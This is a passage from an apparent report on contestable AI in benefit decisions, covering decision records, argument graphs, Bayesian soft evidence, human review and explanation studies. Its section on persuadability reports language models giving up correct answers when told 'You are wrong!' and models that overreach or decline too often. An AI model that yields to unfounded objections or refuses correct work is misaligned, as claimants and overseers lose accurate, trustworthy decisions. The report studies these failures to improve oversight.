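To find the step that caused a refusal, an official has to change a step and run the rest again, not just read the trace. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) lists what a record must contain for this to be possible: the exact model version, all the input the agent had, the settings that controlled random choices, what any monitoring system had access to, the agent's permissions, and enough detail to recreate its tools and environment.

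Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, explains why the random choices matter, using an artificial chain of four steps. The first step has no influence, and the second largely determines the result. If an investigator changes the first step and reruns all the later ones with new random choices, the second step may change too. The average result then shifts exactly as much as if the investigator had changed the second step. In the benefit case, opening the file could look just as responsible for the refusal as misidentifying the sender.

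Reusing the original random choices fixes this, because changing the first step then has no effect on the result. But in about one run in ten, changing the second step also has no effect, because its direct influence and its influence through a later step cancel out. An official who finds no effect in a single rerun therefore cannot conclude that the step was irrelevant.

Saving the seed and setting the randomness to zero is not enough to reproduce a language model's decision. Servers often process several requests together, and the size of the group can slightly change the calculations. Mahale therefore also wants a record of the hardware and software that ran the model. He would tie each random choice to its place in the run. This takes no extra effort if developers plan for it, but it is impossible to add afterwards. He has not tested his specification on a working system.

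### Putting records before explanations

Cobbe and her co-authors argue that records of the whole process often matter more than an explanation of the model. They draw on English administrative law, under which officials have no general duty to give reasons. Courts mostly examine whether an official reached the decision properly, for example by considering everything relevant and nothing irrelevant.

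This works well for the benefit claim. The record would show that the software labelled a payment as income and that nobody asked the claimant about it. A reviewer could criticise the label and the failure to ask without knowing how the network turned the label into 0.40. If the record listed her postcode among the inputs, the reviewer could also object that it should not have been used.

But the record alone would not show whether the postcode changed the result. If every refused claimant's record contained a postcode, the agency would not know whom it had wrongly refused. It would have to rerun the claims without the postcodes, which is a form of post-hoc explanation. Still, an agency that can keep either explanations or complete records and a model it can run should choose the records and model, because it can produce explanations from them later but cannot recover a lost bank statement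 or an overwritten network from an explanation.

Reconstructing a decision requires records that are organised as well as complete. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tests this with 44 records from AI agents that develop trading strategies. When the files were arranged by stage and linked to each other, a language model acting as auditor found all the evidence it needed, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. When the same files were unordered, it found 43 per cent of the evidence, and none of the decisions could be replayed. Cobbe and her co-authors also warn that incomplete records can misdirect blame. If the agency logged the caseworker's clicks but not the software's label, the mistake could look like hers.

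People may also change their behaviour because someone is keeping records. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites research in which most people who noticed such a change thought it was for the better, but some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records. A caseworker under pressure could tick "reviewed" on every refusal. The agency would learn more by also recording how long she had each file open, though a long time would not prove that she had read it.

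## How each design responds to counterarguments and uncertainty

Once the official has the June records, the claimant can dispute what is in them. She could say that a fact is wrong, because the payment was her sister repaying a loan, or that a rule is wrong, because one small payment should not outweigh 18 months of contributions. She could also say that the records leave out something relevant. For example, if the payment was for work she finished before losing her job, the system may have no field for the date of the work.

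The same objection can correct a fact in one system and raise a missing consideration in another. For example, a claimant might say that the money her sister gave her was repayment of a loan. If the file has a field that reads either "income" or "loan repayment", she is correcting a fact. If it records only the total she received from other people, that total is right, and the loan is a consideration missing from the file.

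| Design | A fact is wrong | A rule is wrong | A consideration is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque network | Correct the input and rerun | No separate rule to change, so retrain | Add an input and retrain |
| Scorecard or decision tree | Correct the entry and rescore | Change the points or the condition | Add an item or a condition |
| Concept bottleneck model | Correct the concept and rescore | Change the final formula | Add a concept, label examples and retrain |
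| Argument graph | Attack the argument or lower its score | Attack the argument that states the rule | Add an argument |
| Bayesian network | Correct the evidence and recalculate | Change the probability tables | Add a variable and its probabilities |
| Language model in conversation | Tell the model | Tell the model | Tell the model |

Correcting a fact works about equally well in both designs. On the scorecard, removing the income entry raises the claimant's total from −1 to 4. The opaque network might give the corrected claim 0.72, and the agency would approve it without anyone knowing how the network reached that score. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* objects that challenging a LIME or SHAP explanation only challenges an approximation of the model. But this claimant is challenging the file, and the agency can correct it and rerun the model itself.

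One correction may not be enough if several conditions each rule out a claim. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of an American family that applies for public housing but has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home. Either fact alone bars the family. A language model correctly cited the assets when explaining the refusal but left out the home. A family that followed this explanation would reduce its assets, reapply and be refused again.

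Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules, three of them for American benefits. In six of the seven sets, when a refusal had several reasons, fixing only one almost never reversed it. The strongest models cited enough facts to make a reversal possible in 92 to 99 per cent of these cases, but the weakest did so in only 23 per cent. Most of the models that reasoned before answering fell below 80 per cent when there were four or more independent reasons. An agency with explicit rules can avoid leaving out reasons by having a program list every condition that blocks the claim.

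Objections to rules are harder for the agency to act on when it uses an opaque network. It could add the claimant's case to the training data with the right answer, but one case among thousands would probably change nothing. On the scorecard, it could cut the deduction for income from five points to two, which would give her 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 points, just enough for approval. Everyone else with contributions, confirmed residence and recorded income would then be approved too, so a caseworker should not make that change to settle one appeal.

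Leofante and colleagues argue that a system people can contest needs a method of redress as well as an explanation. In their loan example, redress could mean adding an exception for parental leave to the rule on continuous employment.

### Adding the loan to the argument graph

An argument graph can take in a new consideration without retraining. Suppose the claimant sends a letter from her sister, and the agency adds an argument, scored 0.75, that the payment repaid a loan. It attacks the income argument.

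| Argument | Role | Base score | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant is entitled to the benefit | Claim | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| She has 18 months of contributions | Supports the claim | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The payment looks like income | Attacks the claim | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The payment repaid a loan | Attacks the income argument | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Under DF-QuAD, the income argument's strength falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.2. The contributions argument is now stronger by 0.4, so the claim's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70 and the agency approves the claim.

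Freedman and colleagues proved that DF-QuAD has two properties that make this kind of objection predictable. They call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. The loan argument is pro because it attacks an attacker.

- **Base score contestability:** raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of a con argument never increases it.
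- **Argument relation contestability:** adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never increases it.

The properties guarantee only the direction of any change. A valid objection can leave the score unchanged, for example when another attacker already has a strength of 1. Freedman and colleagues note that the quadratic energy rule satisfies stricter versions of the properties, under which the score has to move, though it may move too little to change the decision.

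The properties also don't check whether the objection is true. The loan argument needs a score just above 0.25 for this claim to be approved. At 0.3, the income argument falls to 0.56 and the claim passes at 0.52. If the agency gave every unsupported objection a score of 0.3, anyone with the same contributions and a similar payment could get a claim approved by mentioning a loan.

The agency can answer the objection in the same way. Suppose the law excludes repaid loans only if there is a written agreement, and the claimant has none. An argument making this point, with a score of 0.9, would reduce the loan argument to 0.075. The income argument would recover to 0.74, and the claim would fail at 0.43. The claimant would then know that she needs a written loan agreement.

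Users of ArgLLM-App, the prototype by Dejl and colleagues, can change an argument's score with a slider. They can also type information into a chat, and the system can turn it into supporting or attacking arguments. The slider would be risky in a benefit office, because a user could set the income argument's score to zero without giving a reason. An agency might let claimants add arguments but have officials set the scores and record why.

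### From one claim to future claims

Approving this claim doesn't help the next person whose sister repays a loan. Dejl and colleagues distinguish local contestability, which lets people correct one decision, from global contestability, where an objection in one case can improve decisions in others. Their system ArgEval, published in March 2026, uses the same graphs for every case, so a change to an argument applies to every later case that meets the argument's condition.

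The researchers tested ArgEval on 360 invented patients with an aggressive brain tumour. Each patient had nine possible treatments, so they compared 3,240 recommendations with labels based on rules that an oncologist had reviewed. They deliberately chose a moderately accurate version of ArgEval and examined its mistakes for one patient. It had ranked surgery and a long course of radiotherapy, both unsuitable, above a suitable drug.

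The researchers made two corrections. For the radiotherapy, they slightly lowered the scores of the supporting arguments and raised those of the attacking ones. For the surgery, the graph already contained the right objections, but the language model had not applied them to a tumour in the thalamus, so the researchers clarified the descriptions of two facts the model had to extract.

These corrections raised the share of matching recommendations across all patients from 80.09 to 87.84 per cent, adding about 250 matches. The system's score for ranking the treatments, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.9654 to 0.9775.

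The result shows that a correction made for one patient can improve recommendations for others, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers chose the version and the patient and made the corrections themselves. The labels also followed rules based on a few patient characteristics, so one correction could easily fit many patients. When the same language model scored treatments directly, it matched 87.75 per cent of the labels, only about three fewer recommendations than the corrected graphs matched.

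Mistaken corrections spread to other claims just as easily. If an official sympathised with one claimant and lowered the general score for "the payment looks like income" from 0.8 to 0.5, everyone with an unexplained payment and the same contributions would pass at 0.55. A safer correction would add a general argument about repaid loans that applies only when a document confirms the loan. The agency could run the new graph on old claims before adopting it, which would also reveal people it had wrongly refused.

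### Objecting to a language model in conversation

A language model can take in any objection that a claimant can put into words, but no fixed rule determines how it will respond. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, say that judges must be open to changing their minds to give people a fair hearing, but must judge the case itself rather than always agree with the most skilful advocate. They gave language models appeal cases that had divided human judges, with arguments from stronger and weaker advocates. An agency could run a similar test by submitting the same claim once with a plain letter and once with a polished one.

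Language models can be both too reluctant and too ready to change their answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them advice supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy. When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma 3 12B changed that answer 39 per cent of the time if it was visible and 85 per cent if it was hidden. Across all types of advice, the rates were 13.1 and 32.5 per cent.

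The researchers also compared the changes in confidence with Bayes' rule, which specifies how far new evidence should move a probability. Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident, and a source that is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. The odds should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.7, which means a confidence of 63 per cent. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as the rule required. A fall that large would leave the model in this example about 37 per cent confident, and it would switch answers. An agency could hide the original refusal from a model that reviews appeals to keep it from defending that refusal, but the model might then give in to objections too easily.

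Models also differ widely in how they respond to an objection that gives no reason. *Certainty robustness* (2026) reports how three models, all since superseded, responded when users told them "You are wrong!"

| Model | Correct before | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers fixed | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 93 | 11 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 30 | 11 | 114 |
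| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 14 | 11 | 166 |

Each model fixed the same number of mistakes, so the large differences came from the right answers they gave up.

Challenging a model's answer can be more useful when the model has room to reason. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models multiple-choice questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With replies limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B fixed 12.3 per cent of its wrong answers. With up to 1,024 tokens, it fixed 43.2 per cent. It also abandoned 13.6 per cent of its right answers, but its accuracy still rose by 5.7 percentage points.

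Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. If a is the initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it fixes and k the share of right answers it abandons, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

The challenge helps only if the model's initial accuracy, a, is below c/(c + k), which is 76 per cent here. Qwen3-4B started at 66 per cent, so its accuracy rose. With the same c and k, a model that decided 90 per cent of claims correctly would lose about eight percentage points. The rates vary with the task, so an agency would have to measure them on its own claims. Lee also tried adjusting the models' internal values so that they would keep their answers when challenged. One adjustment stopped Qwen3-4B from abandoning right answers, but also nearly stopped it from fixing wrong ones.

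In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separates the effect of challenging a model's answer from the effect of suggesting another answer. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, kept 81 wrong answers when asked to answer again. Further requests corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Stating the correct answer corrected 75 to 95 per cent, depending on the wording. But stating a plausible wrong answer also made models abandon many correct ones.

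These results seem to conflict with Lee's, but Tran asked the models to answer briefly, and Lee found much less self-correction when replies were short. The questions also differed, since Lee's models chose from four options and Tran's had to produce their own answers.

By objecting that the payment was a loan repayment, the claimant gives the model an answer. Tran's findings suggest that a model may adopt this answer whether or not it is true. A convincing false explanation makes this problem worse. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that wrong suggestions lowered performance by 34 per cent on average when they came with a justification written by another model, compared with 11 and 7 per cent when they were presented in two other ways.

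An argument graph still has this weakness if a language model scores the loan argument, because the model could give it 0.75 based on a well-written false letter. But the graph confines the letter's influence to one visible score. An official can ask for the loan agreement and lower that score if there isn't one, without reassessing her contributions.

### Uncertain facts, models and explanations

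The score of 0.40 does not show how confident the agency should be in it. The agency may be uncertain whether the payment was income, whether the model is reliable for claims like this one, and whether the explanation describes the model accurately.

When a fact is uncertain, such as whether a payment counts as income, the agency can assess the claim both ways. If the claim fails either way, the uncertainty does not affect the decision. On the scorecard, whether the claimant passes depends entirely on how the payment is labeled.

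Uncertainty about the model depends partly on how much data supports the score. In the decision tree, 0.40 is the share of similar past claims that proved valid. If this group contained 1,000 claims, a 95 per cent range for the true share would be about 0.37 to 0.43. With 20 claims, it would be about 0.22 to 0.61, which includes the approval threshold. For a neural network, the agency could train 20 versions from different random starting points and count how many would approve the claim. If six would, the refusal depends partly on the random starting point.

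The explanation adds its own uncertainty. SHAP software that samples the orders in which inputs are filled in can calculate a range from the spread of the results. In the claimant's case, the payment's effect varies between −0.30 and −0.40 across the six orders, with a standard deviation of 0.041. If the software drew 16 orders at random, the typical error in the average would be 0.041/√16, or about 0.01, which gives a rough 95 per cent range of −0.37 to −0.33. The agency could safely say that the payment mattered most, because the ranges for contributions and residence would be much closer to zero.

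The agency can report how much each LIME weight varies over repeated runs, but a narrow range does not make the explanation accurate. In the three-input example, LIME used all eight possible copies, so its weights would never vary, but they still only approximated the network.

These ranges also don't cover uncertainty about whether the file is accurate. SHAP could measure the effect of the word "income" to three decimal places even if that word was wrong.

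### Soft evidence in a Bayesian network

In the Glassbox design, a Bayesian network makes the decision. Such a network can include doubt about a fact in its calculation. Leonelli proposes treating the language model's reading of a document as soft evidence, which shifts the probability of a fact without settling whether it is true.

Suppose that 20 per cent of similar claimants have income, so the prior probability is 0.2. The language model reads the bank statement and reports income. If it reports this three times as often for people who have income as for people who do not, the likelihood ratio is 3. The calculation uses odds:

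- Prior odds: 0.2/0.8 = 0.25
- Odds after the reading: 0.25 × 3 = 0.75
- Probability of income: 0.75/1.75 = 0.43

Hard evidence would set the probability of the reading to 1, and no later document could then change it through the ordinary calculation. The sister's letter can still count if the reading is entered as soft evidence. If such letters are five times as common when a payment repaid a loan as when it was income, the letter lowers the odds of income from 0.75 to 0.75/5 = 0.15, and the probability to 0.13.

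The right ratio is hard to find. Leonelli says that nobody has worked out when a language model's own probabilities can supply it. The agency could estimate one from old claims that caseworkers have checked. If the model reported income for 60 per cent of people who had it and 20 per cent of those who did not, the ratio would be 3. But this is an average, and a clear payslip should count for more than an ambiguous transfer.

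Asking the model again can also create false certainty, because it might make the same mistake twice. If the network counted a second reading of the same statement as new evidence, the probability would rise from 0.43 to 0.69.

### Scores in an argument graph

The numbers in an argument graph look like probabilities, but a claim with a strength of 0.40 does not necessarily have a 40 per cent chance of being valid. A base score can also combine judgements of how certain an argument is and how important it is. "She may have earned €1,400" is doubtful but important, while "she certainly earned €40" is certain but minor, and both might get 0.5. More evidence could settle the doubt about the €1,400, but it would not make the €40 more important.

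*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways of producing these scores. The simplest was to ask the language model for its confidence in an argument. The other three had the model generate ten responses and measured how much they varied in meaning or contradicted one another. The researchers put each set of scores into argument graphs and checked how often the final answers were right.

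Results reported in October 2025 covered 36 combinations of model, dataset and graph. Asking directly was best in 25, and in the other 11 it was not significantly worse than the best method. LUQ, which checks whether the responses support or contradict one another, was best or tied for best in 10. Asking directly also took less computation, because the other methods needed several responses and a second model to compare them.

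This is a reason to start with the simple method, but the models were small and the researchers ran each combination only once. They also had to convert the other methods' results to a scale from 0 to 1, which may have made those methods less accurate. Like Freedman and colleagues, they judged the scores only by whether the final answers were right.

An agency can vary a doubtful score to check how much the decision depends on it. If the income argument could reasonably score anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, the original claim would score between 0.55 and 0.35, so the refusal depended on the exact number. Once the loan argument is in the graph, varying its score from 0.5 to 0.9 while the income argument stays at 0.8 keeps the claim between 0.60 and 0.76, so the approval does not depend on whether the letter deserves exactly 0.75.

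### When to pass the case to a person

Letting a language model decide when it needs help would be risky. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on cancer treatment decisions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview overreached unsafely or committed too early on about 21 per cent of the items based on clinical guidelines, while the other seven did so on 4.2 to 7.7 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also followed the guidelines less closely than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so replacing a model with a newer one can change how cautious a system is. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) found that GPT models were among the least likely to decline to answer multiple-choice questions.

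A model can also decline too often. When Tran gave Qwen2.5-7B the option to decline, it did so on 94 per cent of its persistent errors but also on 62 per cent of the answers it had got right. If an agency sent every declined case to caseworkers, they would receive most of the mistakes but also most of the correct decisions.

The agency could instead compare the cost of a review with the harm it would prevent. A review is worthwhile if:

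p × r × H > c

Here p is the chance that the decision is wrong, r the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer would correct, H the harm of a wrong decision, and c the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs €30, a wrong refusal costs the claimant €1,500, and reviewers correct half of the wrong refusals they review. The agency should then review any refusal with more than a 4 per cent chance of being wrong.

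Under the decision tree, this refusal has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, far above that limit. A system that flagged claims for review only when their scores were very close to 0.5 would miss it. Before using an argument graph's 0.40 in this way, the agency would need to check what it means by counting how many past claims with similar scores proved valid.

A person should decide some cases whatever the score. These include claims where correcting a disputed fact would reverse the decision, as it would here, and claims where a Bayesian network still detects a conflict after the language model has reread the file. A person should also decide when the objection concerns a rule or a consideration that the system cannot take into account, since running the system again would only repeat the refusal. A caseworker may be able to make an exception for the claimant, but should also report the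 problem to whoever can change the rule.

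## Do explanations help people catch errors?

Passing a doubtful claim to a caseworker protects the claimant only if the caseworker notices what the system got wrong. In experiments, explanations have often made people agree with a system more, including when it was wrong, although supporters of both designs expect explanations to help people catch errors.

### How the experiments work

Researchers ask people to decide a set of cases whose correct answers the researchers already know. One group decides alone, a second sees advice from an AI system that gets some of the cases wrong, and a third sees the advice with an explanation. If the explanation is useful, the third group should do better than the second.

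Accuracy alone can hide a problem. For decisions with two options, it depends on three numbers:

accuracy = a × g + (1 − a) × r

Here a is the share of advice that is right, g is how often people accept right advice, and r is how often they correct wrong advice. Suppose 80 per cent of the agency's recommendations are right, and caseworkers accept 90 per cent of those and correct 40 per cent of the wrong ones. Their accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. If explanations raised g to 95 per cent and lowered r to 20 per cent, accuracy would still be 0.80, but caseworkers would catch half as many of the system's mistakes. Researchers therefore also measure over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice).

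### Seeing how the model works

The best-known test of a readable model is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some could see the model's formula, a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about the apartment. Others saw only the price it predicted.

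People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood it. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's output, even though following the model would have made them more accurate.

In one experiment, people who could see a model's formula corrected its overpricing of an apartment less than people who could not. The apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. The result was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

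The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd layout. When they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, the difference almost disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected the model's mistakes better in an experiment where they first made their own estimates.

This weakens the claim that embedded explanations improve oversight, because the formula described exactly how the model made its prediction. People could see from it how the model worked, but not that this apartment was unlike the others. A scorecard that subtracts five points for income has the same limitation. The caseworker would learn more about where to look from a note that the payment came from someone with the claimant's surname.

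*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies, including one by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which post-hoc explanations also made people more likely to accept advice, whether or not it was right.

### Explanations written by language models

Fluent explanations in words have not solved this. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether students had passed a course or whether people earned above a certain income. GPT-4o supplied predictions, about 70 per cent of which were correct, and explanations that were neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

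None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the advice more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and further analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the advice was wrong. Marusich and colleagues note that the results agree with a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that older kinds of explanation often added nothing to the advice alone.

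Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations helped a lot in one task but not in another, which used visual puzzles. In the puzzle task, 27 students got 37.0 per cent right alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. A second study of visual puzzles, with 100 students, also found no significant benefit from explanations.

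The researchers then gave 80 students logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They chose the questions so that the AI answered 60 per cent of them correctly.

| What students saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The answer and the AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
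| The answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations did better than the AI, though they still missed more than half of its mistakes. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument is easy to compare with a written question, while readers have to turn a description of a visual pattern back into shapes. They cannot be sure, because the studies also used different AI models. Each group in the LSAT study had only 20 students.

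These results are encouraging for the agency because a benefit file is mostly text. But an LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, while a bank statement may not show whether a payment was income. A caseworker could follow every step of an argument that it was and still need to ask the claimant about her sister.

Good explanations may also discourage people from reading the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), 208 people checked factual claims with a language model's help. They could either use its verdict or ask for more research, and they could open two source documents with one click. They used 73 per cent of the right verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones, and these rates did not differ significantly between types of explanation.

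When people had no written explanation, 83 per cent opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who had one. The experiment shows that people will open evidence that is easy to reach, but not how many mistakes the documents helped them catch, because every group had access to them. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked on links to outside sources. The agency should therefore put the bank statement on the same screen as the recommendation.

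### Results with clinicians

Most of these participants were students or people recruited online, who might behave differently from professionals. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen measured whether explanations changed performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations were more likely to reduce performance when the AI was wrong.

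Counting studies this way gives small studies the same weight as large ones, and only two of the 45 took place in real clinical settings. Still, 13 studies should have been enough to show a large, reliable benefit if there were one.

Whether explanations help may depend on expertise. In one study in the review, explanations of uncertain advice helped experts but not less experienced clinicians, perhaps because experts could tell whether the reasons made sense. But explanations also improved lay people's performance in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), in which 4,302 people classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal. As with the LSAT questions, the material was text that participants could read themselves.

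*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that measuring accuracy and reliance misses some of the ways clinicians use AI successfully. In claims work, for example, a system might wrongly recommend refusing a claim but prompt the caseworker to phone the claimant about the payment. An experiment that recorded only whether she accepted the recommendation would miss how the system helped her.

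### When an explanation is worth checking

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) describes a theory by Vasconcelos and colleagues that helps explain these results. In this theory, people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they expect to gain, so accepting advice unchecked can be a deliberate choice. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* similarly notes that an explanation's benefit depends largely on whether people can use it to verify the output.

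Suppose a caseworker needs ten minutes to read the claimant's file. The explanation "€400 from M. Keller on 3 May, treated as income", with the entry highlighted, might let her check the label in one minute. An attribution of −0.35 for income saves her almost no time, because she still has to find the payment and work out what it was. A persuasive letter could be worse than no explanation if it convinces her not to check the file.

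She also needs time and authority. If she has two minutes per file and needs a manager's approval to overturn a refusal but not to confirm one, she will probably confirm most refusals. The experiments provide little evidence about this kind of pressure, because participants could overrule the AI without asking anyone.

The agency could ask her to label the payment before she sees the system's label. Le and colleagues report that deciding first can reduce over-reliance. But they also cite studies in which radiologists who decided first relied less on the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

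### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller thinks the AI's recommendation itself is often the problem, because people fixate on it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposes "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the person.

Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor chooses which to explore. The lesion's location, colour and bleeding are evidence for one type of skin cancer, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour are evidence against it. Miller also cites a study in which the trainee anaesthetists who made the best decisions formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it.

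He also criticises readable models as decision support because they show how the machine reached one answer but leave the person to work out the case for the alternatives. In the benefit case, evaluative AI would show the caseworker the evidence for "income" and for "loan repayment". An argument graph already contains much of this evidence, so the agency could show her the arguments and hide the final score.

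Miller intends this for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider. He accepts that it takes more effort and that people may ignore the evidence, just as they ignore explanations.

Le and colleagues tested the idea with 302 people, who classified house prices as low, medium or high. Their tool measured how far each fact x supported an option h:

weight of evidence = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

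This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that a Bayesian network uses for soft evidence. A positive number supports the option, and a negative one counts against it.

| What people saw | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| A recommendation and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, with the recommendation hidden | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for and against every option | 53% | 24% |

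In the last two groups, "advice" means the tool's hidden prediction. Showing evidence for every option also slightly improved people's probability estimates and took no extra time. But when the evidence for one house pointed to the wrong price range, everyone who saw evidence for every option chose that range.

The model was wrong on half of the questions, which made ignoring its advice especially useful, so the result could be different with a more accurate system. Suppose the agency's system is right on 900 of 1,000 claims, and caseworkers behave like the people in this experiment. If they saw recommendations, they would reject about 160 right ones and follow 74 wrong ones, making 234 mistakes. If they saw evidence for both options instead, they would make about 220 mistakes on claims the system got right and 53 on claims it got wrong, or 273 in total. They would catch more of the system's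 errors but make more of their own. People would probably trust a more accurate system more, so the real numbers would differ, but the agency should count both kinds of mistake before hiding its recommendations.

The second test was less favourable. Kornowicz asked 375 people to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The table gives each group's average squared error, so lower is better.

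| Help given | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.200 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 |
| Evidence | 0.185 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 |

The experiment found no sign of the expected improvement. It also does not show that evidence on request made people worse, because the differences were not statistically significant. Only 63 per cent of the people who had to request the evidence opened all of it in every round. They also had to consider 20 facts about each person, while the house-price study used six. The model's error was 0.178, only a little lower than that of people working alone, so they had little to gain from using it.

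Experts may like this kind of tool whether or not it improves their decisions. In *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026), five psychologists reviewed recommendations that came with supporting and contradicting research. They rated the contradicting evidence 4.9 out of 5 for usefulness and gave the tool full marks for its potential to save time. These ratings justify testing the tool further, but they do not show that the psychologists caught more errors. The students in the visual puzzles became more confident without becoming more accurate.

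### Letting people correct the steps

A caseworker can also correct a step in an embedded explanation, but the main demonstrations of this did not test whether ordinary users make good corrections. Koh and colleagues used a program to make the corrections in their tests of concept bottleneck models, and the ArgEval researchers made the corrections themselves. Dejl and colleagues report no user study in their paper on ArgLLM-App.

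The agency could run its own test with 200 old claims whose correct outcomes are known, planting a mistake, such as a mislabelled loan repayment, in 40 of them. It would randomly assign caseworkers to see the recommendation alone, the recommendation with attributions, or a scorecard with facts they can edit.

The agency would have to count the correct decisions that caseworkers spoiled as well as the mistakes they fixed. If caseworkers with the scorecard fixed 24 of the 40 mistakes but spoiled 16 of the 160 correct decisions, they would gain eight correct decisions overall. If caseworkers with attributions fixed only 14 mistakes but spoiled two correct decisions, they would gain 12. Planting a mistake in every fifth claim would also make people more alert than usual, so the agency should repeat the test with mistakes at a realistic rate.

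### Reviewing one claim and auditing the system

A caseworker has to decide whether a claimant should get the benefit, while an auditor has to decide whether the agency should keep using the system. Leofante and colleagues point out that an explanation of one decision can be enough to contest that decision, but contesting the whole model requires an explanation of how it behaves in general.

Suppose the software mislabels a loan repayment in 2 per cent of refusals. A caseworker who reviews 50 refusals a month would see about one such case and might correct it without suspecting a wider problem. An auditor who examines 1,000 refusals would find about 20 and could trace them to the software.

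Readable models seem more useful to the auditor. In the apartment experiments, seeing a short formula helped people predict the model's output, which an auditor needs to do when checking a scorecard against the law. The auditor also has time to study the formula, because no queue of claims is waiting. This is only a reasonable guess, because no one in those experiments audited a model.

Like a language model's written reasoning, attributions can be more useful for an audit than for a single review. If they are sometimes wrong but not always in the same direction, an auditor can still find a pattern across thousands of claims, while a caseworker needs the explanation to be right about the file she has open. One study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed found that explanations of the particular case improved clinicians' performance more than general information about the model did.

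The auditor should also check the human reviewers. If they overturn five refusals in 1,000, and a careful recheck of the rest finds 60 more wrong refusals, the reviewers are catching only one mistake in 13. The agency would then need to find out whether they lack useful explanations, enough time or the authority to disagree.

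## What the law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to give their human reviewers the training and authority to disagree with the system. The Act also covers records and explanations, and some researchers think it favours building explanations in. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe it as promoting "transparency by design rather than relying on post-hoc explainability". In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli argues that the Act's rules on transparency and oversight implicitly require decisions to be contestable, and that post-hoc methods cannot make them contestable.

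Neither the AI Act nor EU data protection law prescribes a design, although both set standards that a poor explanation would fail. Leonelli's view goes further than these texts and would make it unlawful for the benefit agency to rely on an opaque network with a separate explainer.

### The AI Act's duties

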